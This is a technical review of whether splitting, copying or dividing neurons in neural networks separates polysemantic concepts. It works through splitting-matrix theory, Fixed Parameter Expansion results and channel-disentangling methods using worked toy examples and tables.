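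change in loss = (effect of moving the unsplit neuron by εμ) + (ε²/2) Σ qᵢ δᵢᵀSδᵢ

Ordinary training can achieve the first part without any copies. While ordinary training is still lowering the loss, the first part is proportional to ε and outweighs the second, which is proportional to ε², so the copies mostly move together. Splitting matters when ordinary training has stalled at a local optimum, where no small change to the existing weights lowers the loss.

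The second part depends on S, which Liu and colleagues call the splitting matrix. For a neuron that applies a nonlinearity σ to its pre-activation z = w·x, it is

S = average over the examples of e(x) · σ″(z) · xxᵀ

Here e(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output on example x, so it is negative when the output is too low. The factor σ″(z) is the second derivative of the nonlinearity at z, and xxᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of inputs.

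Moving two copies apart changes their average output only where the nonlinearity σ curves. Suppose their pre-activations on an example are z + u and z − u. If σ is linear between those values, the average equals the original output. If σ curves upwards, the average is higher by about ½u²σ″(z). The increase lowers the loss if the original output was too low and raises it if the output was too high.

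Theorem 2.3 then gives the best split in terms of the eigenvectors of S, the directions that the matrix stretches or flips without turning. The stretching factors are the eigenvalues. If the smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, every small split raises the loss. If λ is negative, the best split uses two copies with equal shares and moves them by ε in opposite directions along the eigenvector of λ. The loss then changes by ε²λ/2, and using more than two copies brings no further gain. (The printed theorem has a minus sign before this expression, which would make the change positive. The proof in its appendix and the later paper by Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Aware Neural Architecture Optimization with Fast Splitting Steepest Descent*, have the correct sign.)

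The theorem also predicts what happens to ordinary noisy copies. Wang and colleagues explain that when λ is negative, duplicating the neuron turns its local optimum into a saddle point, because the loss now falls in some directions that didn't exist in the smaller network. If the noise has even a tiny component along the eigenvector of λ, gradient descent makes that component grow exponentially. When all the eigenvalues are positive, gradient descent shrinks the differences between the copies, and they return to the original.

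### A neuron with two concepts

Liu and colleagues don't discuss polysemantic neurons, but we can use their theorem to calculate the splitting matrix for a simple one.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, one for each concept, and the possible examples are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its incoming weights are (a, a), with a positive, so it responds equally to both concepts. It has no bias, and its nonlinearity is smooth, increasing and curved upwards. The two single-concept examples are equally common and have the same error. Then

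S = cI + mJ

where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix with 1 in every position. The number c is the frequency of a single-concept example times its error signal times the curvature there. The number m is the same product for the example with both concepts.

The eigenvector (1, −1) of S, with eigenvalue c, separates the concepts. It strengthens one copy's weight for the first concept and weakens its weight for the second, and does the reverse to the other copy. The eigenvector (1, 1), with eigenvalue c + 2m, strengthens both weights in one copy and weakens both in the other.

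So whether separating the copies helps depends on the sign of c. When c is negative, the neuron's output is too low for single concepts, and separation raises it. When c is positive, the output is already too high, and separation raises it further. The output for both concepts together doesn't change, because each copy gains as much from one concept as it loses from the other.

If the neuron is at its best weights, its errors must balance, so if its output is too low for single concepts, it is too high for the pair. This means m is positive whenever c is negative. In that case c is smaller than c + 2m, and the separating direction also lowers the loss fastest.

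Suppose the nonlinearity is the square of the ReLU, the outgoing weight is 1, the three examples are equally common, and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives the best single neuron's outputs for three sets of targets, listed in the order first concept, second concept, both.

| Target outputs | Best outputs of one neuron | c | Small separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.56, 0.56, 2.22 | −0.30 | Lowers the loss |
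| 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 0 | No effect at this order |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0.44, 0.44, 1.78 | +0.30 | Raises the loss |

With targets 1, 1 and 2, the network should count the concepts present. A single neuron can't do this because squaring makes its output too large when both concepts are present. With two copies, each with outgoing weight ½, training can separate them completely, until their incoming weights are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). Each copy then responds to only one concept, and together they produce the targets exactly.

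With targets 1, 1 and 4, the mixed neuron already fits perfectly. Every error signal is zero, so S is zero and training does not push the copies apart. A larger separation would raise the loss slightly, since it would increase the output for single concepts beyond 1. With targets 0, 0 and 2, the neuron has to detect the combination, and dividing the concepts between the copies makes the combination harder to detect.

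The push is also much weaker for rare concepts. Neel Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, distinguishes alternating interference, where only one of the concepts sharing a direction is present, from simultaneous interference, where both are. If two independent concepts each occur with a small probability p, exactly one is present with probability about 2p, and both with probability p². A mixed neuron can therefore fit the single concepts almost perfectly and get the rare pair wrong while adding little to the average loss.

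For example, suppose each concept occurs independently in 1% of examples, and the targets are still 1, 1 and 2. Then c rises from −0.30 to about −0.0007, and noise between the copies takes about 400 times as many steps to grow by the same factor. Rarity makes it worthwhile for a network to mix two concepts, but it also removes most of the benefit of separating them later.

### Copies with a ReLU

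The splitting matrix doesn't work directly for ReLU neurons because a ReLU's curvature is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it is undefined. Liu and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of the same shape, in all their experiments with ReLU networks.

With a real ReLU, copies can sometimes drift apart without changing the loss. For example, if the cat-and-car neuron has a bias of −1.2 instead of −1, we can replace it with two copies that each have outgoing weight ½. One has incoming weights (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) and the other has (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2). For a cat, their activations are 1.2 and 0.4, which average to the original's 0.8. The output also stays the same for a car, a single part, one part of each, and a cat and a car together. If the training data contain only these cases, the loss doesn't change, so training neither drives the copies apart nor brings them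 back. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, would slowly pull them together, because the separated copies have a larger sum of squares.

If the neuron feeds several outputs, training can separate ReLU copies through their outgoing weights. Suppose a neuron without a bias receives the input (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a car, and feeds a cat output and a car output. Each output should be 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other. A single neuron can't do better than making both outputs ½ for both concepts, which it achieves with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (½, ½).

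Now replace it with two copies, give each the outgoing weights (¼, ¼), and add a tiny amount of noise. If one copy leans slightly towards cats, training strengthens its connection to the cat output and weakens its connection to the car output. These changes in turn make its incoming weight for cats grow and its incoming weight for cars shrink. The other copy goes the opposite way. With very small steps, we can calculate where this process ends:

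| | Activation for a cat | Activation for a car | Weight to cat output | Weight to car output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1.5 | 0.5 | ¾ | −¼ |
| Second copy | 0.5 | 1.5 | −¼ | ¾ |

Both outputs are now exactly right. For a cat, the cat output is ¾ × 1.5 − ¼ × 0.5 = 1, and the car output is −¼ × 1.5 + ¾ × 0.5 = 0. Each copy still responds to both concepts, but the negative outgoing weights cancel the remaining mixture. The loss is therefore zero, and training stops before the copies separate fully. On the selectivity score from the previous section, where a mixed neuron scores 0 and a pure one scores 1, the cat-leaning copy reaches only 0.5.

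The result also depends on how the original neuron's scale is divided between its incoming and outgoing weights, even though this doesn't change the function it computes. If the incoming weights were (½, ½) and the outgoing weights (1, 1), each copy would end up responding to only one concept. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee single-concept neurons, even in a network this small, where mixing concepts initially raised the loss.

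### Splits with negative weights

Under the original method, splitting stops once every neuron's splitting matrix has only positive eigenvalues. In *Steepest Neural Architecture Descent*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2020) found that this limit comes from requiring every copy's share to be positive. If shares can be negative but still sum to 1, some split lowers the loss unless the splitting matrix is zero. In a typical case with two copies, the shares are −1 and 2. Both copies move in the same direction along the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, and the copy with the negative share moves twice as far.

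This gets around a positive c in the two-concept example, but it doesn't produce one neuron per concept, because two copies that move along (1, −1) both lean towards the first concept. The three-copy version instead leaves one copy, with a positive share, where it was and moves two copies, with negative shares, in opposite directions.

For the combination detector with targets 0, 0 and 2, three such copies can fit the targets exactly. The unmoved copy has incoming weights (0.71, 0.71) and outgoing weight 2, and responds to both concepts. The other two are pure, each responding to one concept, with incoming weights (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) and outgoing weights of −½. They cancel the mixed neuron's response to a single concept and leave only its response to the pair. Counting pure neurons would give a misleading impression of success, because the layer still relies on the mixed neuron to detect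 the pair.

Wu and colleagues report that the signed method produced smaller and more accurate networks than the original on several image benchmarks, including ImageNet, and on a benchmark of three-dimensional shapes. In practice they prefer to split a neuron into two copies, because this adds fewer neurons.

### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network with one input, which they grew from one neuron to eight. Splitting a neuron along the predicted eigenvector reduced the loss most, by an amount roughly proportional to the eigenvalue. Their method also reached a lower loss than splitting random neurons in random directions or adding new random neurons. This is good evidence for the theory, but the network was fitting a curve, so it had no obvious concepts for the copies to separate.

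In the main experiment they grew two image classifiers, MobileNet and VGG19, on the small images of CIFAR-10. They started with narrow networks, trained each until it stopped improving, split the most promising channels to add 30% more, then repeated the process. The resulting networks were more accurate than networks of similar size made by removing neurons from a large trained model. In spoken keyword recognition, a network grown the same way reached 95.4% accuracy with about a third fewer parameters than the best earlier design, which reached 94.9%.

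These results concern network size and accuracy. When Liu and colleagues reset the grown CIFAR-10 networks to random weights and retrained them, accuracy was about the same or better. The benefit therefore came largely from the number of channels in each layer, so we can infer little from accuracy about what individual splits did to a neuron's meaning.

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues bears more directly on concepts. They used a handwritten-digit network with a layer of prototypes, which are neurons that measure how far an image lies from a stored example. Training pushes each prototype to resemble real images, and a decoder can turn it into a picture. The researchers started with a single prototype and let their method choose which ones to split. It tended to choose blurry, ambiguous prototypes and replace each with two clearer ones. The most negative eigenvalues also tended to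 belong to the prototypes that were hardest to interpret.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that splitting can separate a mixture when the network needs more units and its design favours clear ones. Their network was still too small for its task, and it had a built-in pressure towards recognisable prototypes, which ordinary neurons lack. A finished network that already performs well may meet neither condition. A blurry digit that resolves into two clear ones resembles a mixed neuron separating into its concepts, but the prototypes aren't neurons of the usual type, because they respond to distance instead of a weighted sum of inputs. Liu and colleagues also judged the prototypes' clarity by eye.

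### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would be to widen a layer of a trained network with noisy copies, train it further, and check which concepts each copy responds to. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports the nearest result, lower polysemanticity on Boolean tasks, but its method divides the incoming weights among the new neurons instead of copying them in full.

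The test would need at least one control, in which the original network gets the same additional training without being widened, since training alone may change what neurons respond to. Before counting neurons, it would also have to merge any copies that remained identical. Measuring success is harder. Nanda calls the available measures somewhat limited. One that Nanda's list describes is the share of neurons that seem monosemantic to someone who spends a minute looking at each neuron's ten strongest examples. A copy with activation 1.5 for cats and 0.5 for cars would probably pass, because its ten strongest examples would all be cats.

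Even if training separated the copies by concept, the network would no longer compute its original function. At a local optimum, training separates copies because this corrects the original network's errors, so the outputs change most where mixing concepts caused mistakes.

We could instead train the widened network to reproduce the original network's outputs. Exact copies already do this perfectly, so the error is zero and training leaves them unchanged. If the copies are slightly noisy, the only errors come from the noise, and training can remove them by making the copies exact again. To separate concepts while keeping the function, the training objective would need an extra term that rewards separation, such as a penalty on the number of neurons active at once. The copies would then specialise because of that penalty, and the result would depend on how well the penalty matched the concepts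 the network uses.

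## What happens when copies divide the incoming weights and keep their own nonlinearity?

Giving each copy only some of the original neuron's incoming weights makes the copies differ more directly than further training does. If one copy of the cat-and-car neuron keeps the two cat weights and the other keeps the two car weights, the first can't respond to cars. Each part, or subunit, still applies its own ReLU and sends the result to the next layer. This can separate concepts, but it also changes the network's function, because the sum of two ReLUs applied separately doesn't always equal one ReLU applied to the combined input.

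### The error from separate nonlinearities

Suppose the subunits have pre-activations p and q, and the original neuron has pre-activation p + q. If p and q are both positive, both ReLUs pass them on and the total is right. If both are negative, the subunits and the original all output zero. The total is wrong only when the signs differ:

ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(p + q) = the smaller of |p| and |q| if p and q have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

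For example, if p is 3 and q is −2, the original neuron's activation is 1, but the subunits' activations add up to 3. In the original neuron, the −2 cancels part of the 3. With separate ReLUs, the negative part becomes zero and cancels nothing, so any error is an excess. With more than two subunits, the excess is the smaller of the sum of the positive pre-activations and the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones.

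Real neurons have many positive and negative weights, so the signs of the parts will often differ. As a rough guide, suppose a neuron has no bias and the pre-activations of its parts are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. Splitting the neuron in two then raises the average summed output by about 41%, and splitting it in four doubles it. Smaller outgoing weights could correct the average, but not the error on individual inputs.

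The formula assumes that the subunits' biases add up to the original's. For the cat-and-car neuron, which has a bias of −1, each subunit would get −½. We could also give each subunit the full −1, as in the split at the end of the section on exact copies. The table compares the two choices, with an outgoing weight of 1 for every unit.

| What is present | Original | Subunits with bias −½ | Subunits with bias −1 |
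|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One part only | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
| One part of each | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With halved biases, a cat gives 1½ instead of 1, because the car subunit's ReLU changes its −½ to zero, so it no longer lowers the total. With full biases, the two subunits have activations (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a car, so the total is right for both. Two errors happen to cancel in these cases, since the extra bias lowers the total by 1 and the separate ReLUs raise it by 1. They don't cancel when the input has one part of each, or a cat and a car together.

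Either way, each subunit responds to only one concept. But this works only because we knew which inputs belonged to cats. Suppose instead that the first subunit gets eyes and wheels, and the second gets whiskers and windows, each with bias −1. A whole cat or a whole car then supplies each subunit with only one part, which is too little to activate it, while eyes next to wheels still activate the first subunit. Both subunits mix the two concepts, and neither detects a cat or a car. Only one of the three ways to divide four inputs into two pairs separates the cat from the car.

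### Fixed Parameter Expansion

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kong, Subramanian and colleagues developed this kind of division into a method called Fixed Parameter Expansion. They wanted to know whether a network improves when the same number of non-zero weights is spread over more neurons. If features interfere because they share neurons, more neurons should help even without more weights.

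To split a neuron by an expansion factor α, the method makes α copies and assigns each input to exactly one of them. A mask sets each copy's other incoming weights to zero and keeps them there during later training. Every copy gets the original's full bias and outgoing weights. Net2WiderNet has to divide the outgoing weights because each of its copies carries the whole signal, whereas here each copy carries only part of it.

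The number of incoming weights stays the same, but the number of outgoing weights grows by a factor of α. To return to the original count, the method removes the weights closest to zero from both layers. How many it removes depends on the number of outputs. With 32 inputs, 8 neurons and one output, splitting each neuron in two adds only 8 weights to the original 264, not counting biases. With 512 inputs, 8 neurons and 100 outputs, it adds 800 to the original 4,896, so the method removes about 14% of the enlarged network's weights. Splitting each neuron in four would raise that share to about a third.

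In most of the experiments, Kong and colleagues trained the original network for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), by which time it had nearly converged. They then split it and trained it for another 25. They also trained the unsplit, or dense, network for 50 epochs, so the extra training alone can't explain a difference between the two.

The separate ReLUs, repeated biases and removed weights all change the network's function when neurons are split. The paper doesn't report how far accuracy drops immediately after the split. All its accuracy tables describe networks after retraining, when they may have recovered from the damage or learned something new, so the experiments don't show how much of the original function survives.

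### A task with known concepts

The clearest evidence comes from a task in which Kong and colleagues chose the features themselves. The input is a list of true-or-false variables, divided into groups of four called clauses. The answer is yes if all four variables in at least one clause are true. Each variable belongs to only one clause, and they treat each clause as a feature.

The answer is yes for half of the examples. A quarter are near misses, in which one variable from an otherwise complete clause is false, and the other quarter are random inputs that complete no clause. True variables enter the network as numbers between 3 and 3.5, and false ones as numbers between 0 and 0.5.

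A neuron can detect a four-variable clause if it has positive weights on those variables, a negative bias large enough that three of them can't activate the neuron, and a positive outgoing weight. It works like the pure cat neuron, but with four parts instead of two. Kong and colleagues call this pattern of signs a code and look for it in the trained weights.

In their first example, the formula has 8 clauses and the network has 8 hidden neurons. They trained the network for 1,000 epochs, split every neuron in two, and trained it for another 1,000.

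| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| Split at random, 16 subunits | 88.7% |
| Split by clause, 16 subunits | 99.4% |

The dense network had clear codes for only four of the eight clauses, while the network split by clause had clear codes for all eight. Splitting by clause keeps a clause's four variables together in one subunit, which gives the network information about the answer that the dense network had to learn. The random split provides no such information and still gained 10 percentage points.

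Kong and colleagues conclude that the small network was limited by neurons sharing features. Its neurons did share features, but they didn't have to, because eight neurons are enough for the task's eight clauses. If a neuron has weight 1 on each variable of its clause, weight 0 on all others and a bias of −11, a complete clause gives it an activation of at least 1. Three true variables and a false one add up to at most 11, so the neuron stays at zero. A dense network with one such neuron per clause would make no errors. Training didn't find this solution, but the split seems to have helped it improve on the one it did find. The sharing looks more like the polysemanticity that arises without a shortage of neurons than like superposition.

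Even the split by clause gave each subunit four whole clauses rather than one, because each neuron's two subunits divided the 32 variables into 16 each. The masks removed half of the possible mixing, and any further specialisation had to come from training.

Kong and colleagues then varied the numbers of neurons and clauses, at expansion factors of 2 and 4. The benefit was generally larger with fewer neurons and more clauses, although with 8 neurons it stopped growing at about 16 clauses. Splitting by clause consistently did better than splitting at random. This fits the idea that sharing causes the errors, at least in networks with fewer neurons than clauses.

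### Why a random split might reduce interference

To explain why random splits help, the paper estimates how often clauses collide. A neuron covers a clause if it receives all four of the clause's variables, and two clauses collide if the same neuron covers both. In a dense network every neuron receives every variable, so every pair of clauses collides in every neuron. Eight clauses form 28 pairs, so 8 neurons have 8 × 28 = 224 collisions.

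After a random split, each subunit receives a fraction 1/α of the variables. If a clause has k variables, the chance that a subunit covers two particular clauses is about (1/α)²ᵏ, because it must receive all 2k variables. There are α times as many subunits, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about α²ᵏ⁻¹. With α = 2 and k = 4, this factor is 128, which would reduce the 224 collisions to about 2.

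Splitting also makes it less likely that any subunit covers a given clause. The same analysis finds that a network of r neurons covers all C clauses, except with a small probability ε, if

r > αᵏ⁻¹ ln(C/ε)

For 8 clauses, α = 2 and a 5% chance of missing any, this requires 41 neurons before the split, or 325 for α = 4. The first example had only 8 neurons. Counting the ways to divide 32 variables into two halves, we should expect about three of its eight clauses to have no subunit that receives all four variables. The network must then combine several subunits to detect those clauses. The trained weights are consistent with this. Although random splitting improved accuracy, Kong and colleagues note that codes in the randomly split network are "more broken between neurons".

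The definition of a collision also leaves out most of the mixing. If a subunit receives three variables from each of two clauses, both clauses can activate it, but it doesn't count as a collision because it covers neither. In the first example, a subunit with a random half of the variables receives at least one variable from 7.6 of the 8 clauses on average. Training may later reduce many of these connections, but the division hardly reduces the number of concepts that reach each subunit.

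### Measuring feature capacity

The paper supports its explanation with two measures computed from the incoming weights. One is feature capacity, which Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define as the fraction of a dimension that a layer devotes to a feature. Let Wᵢ be the list of weights from feature i to every neuron in the layer. Its capacity is

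Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures the feature's own strength, and the denominator adds its overlap with the others. If there is no overlap, the capacity is 1. If two features have identical weights, each has a capacity of ½, and a feature with no weights has a capacity of 0.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of neurons. In their toy model, the most important features tend to get a whole dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Widening a layer raises the limit on total capacity, which gives a theoretical reason to expect less sharing.

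The other measure is the average cosine similarity between the neurons' incoming weight vectors. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a lower average means the neurons weight their inputs more differently. The table gives both measures for networks that started with 8 neurons.

| Clauses | Capacity, dense | Capacity, by clause | Capacity, random | Similarity, dense | Similarity, by clause | Similarity, random |
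|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 0.332 | 0.230 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 3.94 | 6.98 | 6.85 | 0.291 | 0.150 | 0.171 |
| 15 | 5.58 | 10.79 | 10.90 | 0.275 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| 32 | 7.70 | 16.87 | 13.80 | 0.262 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

Kong and colleagues don't state the expansion factor for these figures. It must have been more than 2, because a factor of 2 gives only 16 neurons, too few for a total capacity of 16.87. It was presumably 4, the other factor they used on this task, which gives 32 subunits.

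Both measures improved after either kind of split, but part of the improvement follows directly from the masks. If we treat the cat-and-car neuron's four equally weighted inputs as features, each has a capacity of ¼ before the split, for a total of 1. Splitting by concept puts two inputs in each subunit, so each input has a capacity of ½ and the total is 2. Pairing eyes with wheels and whiskers with windows gives the same capacities and total, even though it doesn't separate the cat inputs from the car inputs.

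Cosine similarity has the same problem. Subunits from the same neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is zero. Subunits from different neurons share only some inputs, which on average divides their similarity by about the expansion factor α. For the network with 8 clauses, a random split in four should therefore reduce the average from 0.291 to about 0.07 before any retraining. After retraining it was 0.171. If the expansion factor was 4, the masks alone lowered the average below this value, and retraining then made the subunits somewhat more alike.

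With 8 clauses, the dense network's total capacity was 3.94, about half of what its 8 neurons allow, so it had room to separate the clauses further. With 32 clauses, its total capacity was 7.70, close to the limit of 8, so it was short of neurons.

Kong and colleagues also report that when they vary the number of neurons, lower interference goes with larger accuracy gains. This is some evidence for a link, but both quantities depend on the number of neurons, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. The measures also don't distinguish the two kinds of split in most cases, even though splitting by clause gives consistently higher accuracy.

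### Low interference is not one concept per neuron

Even a real rise in capacity wouldn't prove that neurons had become monosemantic. Scherlis and colleagues note that capacity stays the same when the features' directions rotate together. Suppose a cat feature feeds two neurons with weights (1, 1), and a car feature feeds them with weights (1, −1). The two directions are at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1 and the total is the maximum of 2. But the first neuron receives equal input from cats and cars, so it would look polysemantic to anyone examining it alone.

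The online post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* is about the difference between superposition and polysemantic neurons. A split may reduce superposition without producing a neuron that anyone can label.

### Results on images

Kong and colleagues next tried the method on image classifiers. The inputs were pixels for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and CLIP outputs for CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. CLIP is a large pretrained model that turns each image into a list of numbers.

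Nobody knows the true features of these inputs, so the researchers estimated them from the trained weights. For each pair of inputs, they multiplied the two weights in every neuron and added up the products. The sum is large when neurons tend to use the two inputs in the same way. They grouped inputs with similar patterns and kept each group together when splitting neurons. The table compares this method with a random division.

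| Dataset | Neurons before the split | Dense accuracy | Split by estimated features | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 16 | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.2% |

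The gains are largest for very narrow layers and almost disappear for wider ones. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a random split raised the accuracy of a five-layer network from 13.0% to 13.9% with 6 neurons per layer, and from 46.9% to 47.0% with 16. The method can therefore improve an existing classifier, but mainly one with far too few neurons.

Splitting by estimated features did no better than splitting at random. Kong and colleagues suggest that their grouping probably missed the true features, and that fewer collisions may help regardless of which inputs stay together. Both explanations may be true. The conference's lay summary of *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* describes the subunits as "more specialized pieces". Each subunit receives fewer inputs, but accuracy doesn't measure whether it responds to fewer concepts.

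There is also a simpler explanation for the largest gains. A layer with 4 neurons passes on only 4 numbers, which the classifier must use to tell 100 classes apart. Splitting gives the next layer 8 or 16 numbers, which would help even if none of them had a clear meaning.

Random division did much worse in one set of experiments, where Kong and colleagues trained a convolutional network and the classifier together on raw CIFAR-100 images. With 8 neurons in the split layer and 512 inputs to it, splitting by estimated features reached 42.3% accuracy and splitting at random reached 14.9%. The dense network stayed at 1.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 100 classes. A network at chance has probably not learned distinct concepts for a split to separate, so here the split seems mainly to have rescued a failed training run. With 16 neurons, splitting by estimated features reached 50.4%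 and splitting at random reached 50.0%.

The timing of the split matters too. On CIFAR-100, networks split earlier in training ended up more accurate than those split later. Kong and colleagues suggest that a late split may leave the network stuck with the mixed representations it has already learned. The late splits still did better than no split, but this result is discouraging for anyone who wants to take apart the neurons of a finished network. (Whether networks that start out wide have more single-concept neurons is a separate question.)

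### Do the subunits need separate inputs?

To check whether it matters that subunits share no inputs, Kong and colleagues ran a control in which the masks could overlap. They copied each neuron as before and gave every copy the same number of incoming weights as in the main method, but chose those weights at random for each copy. Two copies of a neuron could therefore read the same input, and some inputs could drop out of all its copies. These are the CIFAR-100 results:

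| Neurons before the split | Dense | Overlapping masks | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from giving each copy separate inputs. The results in wider layers fit this conclusion, since overlapping masks did slightly worse there than no split at all. But in the narrow layers, where splitting helps most, overlapping masks achieved most or all of the gain. With 8 neurons, they added 7 percentage points, compared with 8 for separate inputs.

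The difference in wider layers may also arise because the overlapping version loses part of what each neuron had learned. When a neuron becomes two copies with independent random halves of its inputs, about a quarter of the original weights end up in neither copy. The main method loses only the weights it removes to keep the count fixed. The collision estimate doesn't predict the difference because it assumes that every subunit's inputs are drawn independently, which describes the overlapping masks better than the separate ones.

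Another control used new random masks at every training step and was tested with all the weights, scaled down. It did worse than the dense network at every width, so random masking during training doesn't explain the gains by itself.

### Recovering the clauses from the weights

The most direct evidence about concepts is in an appendix, where Kong and colleagues return to the Boolean task. They traced which connections into the hidden layer contributed to the result for test inputs that complete a clause, then measured the share of connections that at least two clauses used. This share was generally lower in networks split by clause than in dense ones.

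They also grouped the variables by the similarity of their weights and compared the groups with the true clauses. The groups from the networks split by clause matched the clauses better than those from the dense networks in every configuration. The difference shrank as the number of neurons grew, because dense networks with enough neurons also recovered the clauses.

These tests measure whether neurons represent single concepts more directly than accuracy does, but the way the neurons are split makes a good result more likely. Variables from the same clause always go to the same subunit, and variables from different clauses often go to different ones, so the weights already reflect the clause structure before retraining begins. Recovering the clauses after a random split would be stronger evidence, but Kong and colleagues claim the improvement only for the split by clause. They call the analysis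 preliminary, say that the separation is not extreme in every configuration, and describe the method as a way to study interference rather than an interpretability tool. They leave larger architectures, including transformers, to future work.

### When concepts share inputs

The Boolean task suits splitting unusually well because no variable belongs to two clauses. In an image network, an earlier neuron that detects circles might help detect both cats' eyes and cars' wheels. Suppose a later neuron receives three inputs, for a circle, whiskers and a window, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. It fires for a circle with whiskers, which indicates a cat, and for a circle with a window, which indicates a car.

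If each input can go to only one subunit, the cat and car subunits can't both read the circle. If the cat subunit gets it, the car subunit receives only the window. With a bias of −1 in each subunit, a car then gives a total of 0 instead of 1. If both subunits read the circle, a cat and a car each give 1 again, and all three inputs together give 2, as in the original. However, whiskers with a window still give 0 instead of 1, and sharing the circle requires an additional weight.

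To divide a trained neuron usefully, we therefore need to know which inputs each concept uses, and we sometimes have to give the same input to more than one subunit. Even then, the separate ReLUs change the function. This error disappears only if we sum the subunits' parts before applying a single, shared nonlinearity.

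## Can the incoming weights be divided without changing the output?

The incoming weights can be divided in any way without changing the output, provided the network sums the subunits' pre-activations and applies the nonlinearity once, to the total. It is harder to find a division that separates the concepts, and to decide how useful the separation is when the rest of the network still receives only the total.

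### Adding before the nonlinearity

Suppose we write a neuron's incoming weights w as a sum of K weight vectors, w⁽¹⁾ + … + w⁽ᴷ⁾, and its bias b as a sum of K numbers. Subunit k computes w⁽ᵏ⁾·x + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and passes the result on without a nonlinearity. Then

ReLU(Σₖ (w⁽ᵏ⁾·x + b⁽ᵏ⁾)) = ReLU(w·x + b)

for every input x, and the same holds for any other nonlinearity. In practice this takes one extra layer. The subunits form a wide layer without a nonlinearity, and the original layer only has to add up each neuron's subunits and apply its ReLU.

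For the cat-and-car neuron, the cat subunit gets weights (1, 1, 0, 0), the car subunit gets (0, 0, 1, 1), and each gets half of the bias, −½.

| What is present | Cat subunit | Car subunit | Sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −½ | −½ | −1 | 0 |
| One cat part only | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1½ | −½ | 1 | 1 |
| Car | −½ | 1½ | 1 | 1 |
| One part of each | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1½ | 1½ | 3 | 3 |

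The last column matches the original neuron in every row. The match also holds for graded inputs. For the car picture with a hint of an eye, (0.2, 0, 1, 1), the subunits have values −0.3 and 1.5, which add up to the original 1.2.

The guarantee holds for every division, so it isn't evidence that a particular division is good. If one subunit gets eyes and wheels and the other gets whiskers and windows, both have the value ½ for a cat and ½ for a car. The sum is still right, but the subunits haven't separated cats from cars. The sum also stays the same if we add arbitrary weights to one subunit and subtract them from the other.

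The extra layer also doesn't let the network learn anything it couldn't have learned with the original neuron, because a sum of linear subunits is a linear function of the inputs. This kind of widening is therefore useful only for splitting the neuron into parts.

### Splitting a channel by class

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They used the class labels to tell which inputs belong to which concept.

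Their measure of relevance multiplies a channel's activation by the gradient of some later quantity and sums the result over all positions in the image. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the total relevance for that class's output on more than 75% of the class's training images. A channel that is relevant to two classes may be polysemantic, or it may detect a feature the classes share, as when both are breeds of dog.

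To tell these cases apart, Hesse and colleagues compute the average relevance of each channel in the previous layer to the channel in question. They do this separately for the two classes, which gives one list of numbers per class. The same inputs should matter for both classes if they share a concept, and different inputs if the concepts are unrelated. If the cosine similarity of the two lists is below 0.5, they classify the channel as polysemantic. They chose this threshold because almost all pairs of classes below it had labels with very different meanings according to WordNet, a database of word meanings.

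The cat-and-car neuron easily passes this test, since its lists, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), have a similarity of 0. Detection is harder when concepts share inputs. In the earlier neuron with inputs for a circle, whiskers and a window, both concepts use the circle. Its lists are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a similarity of exactly 0.5, so it would narrowly fail the test.

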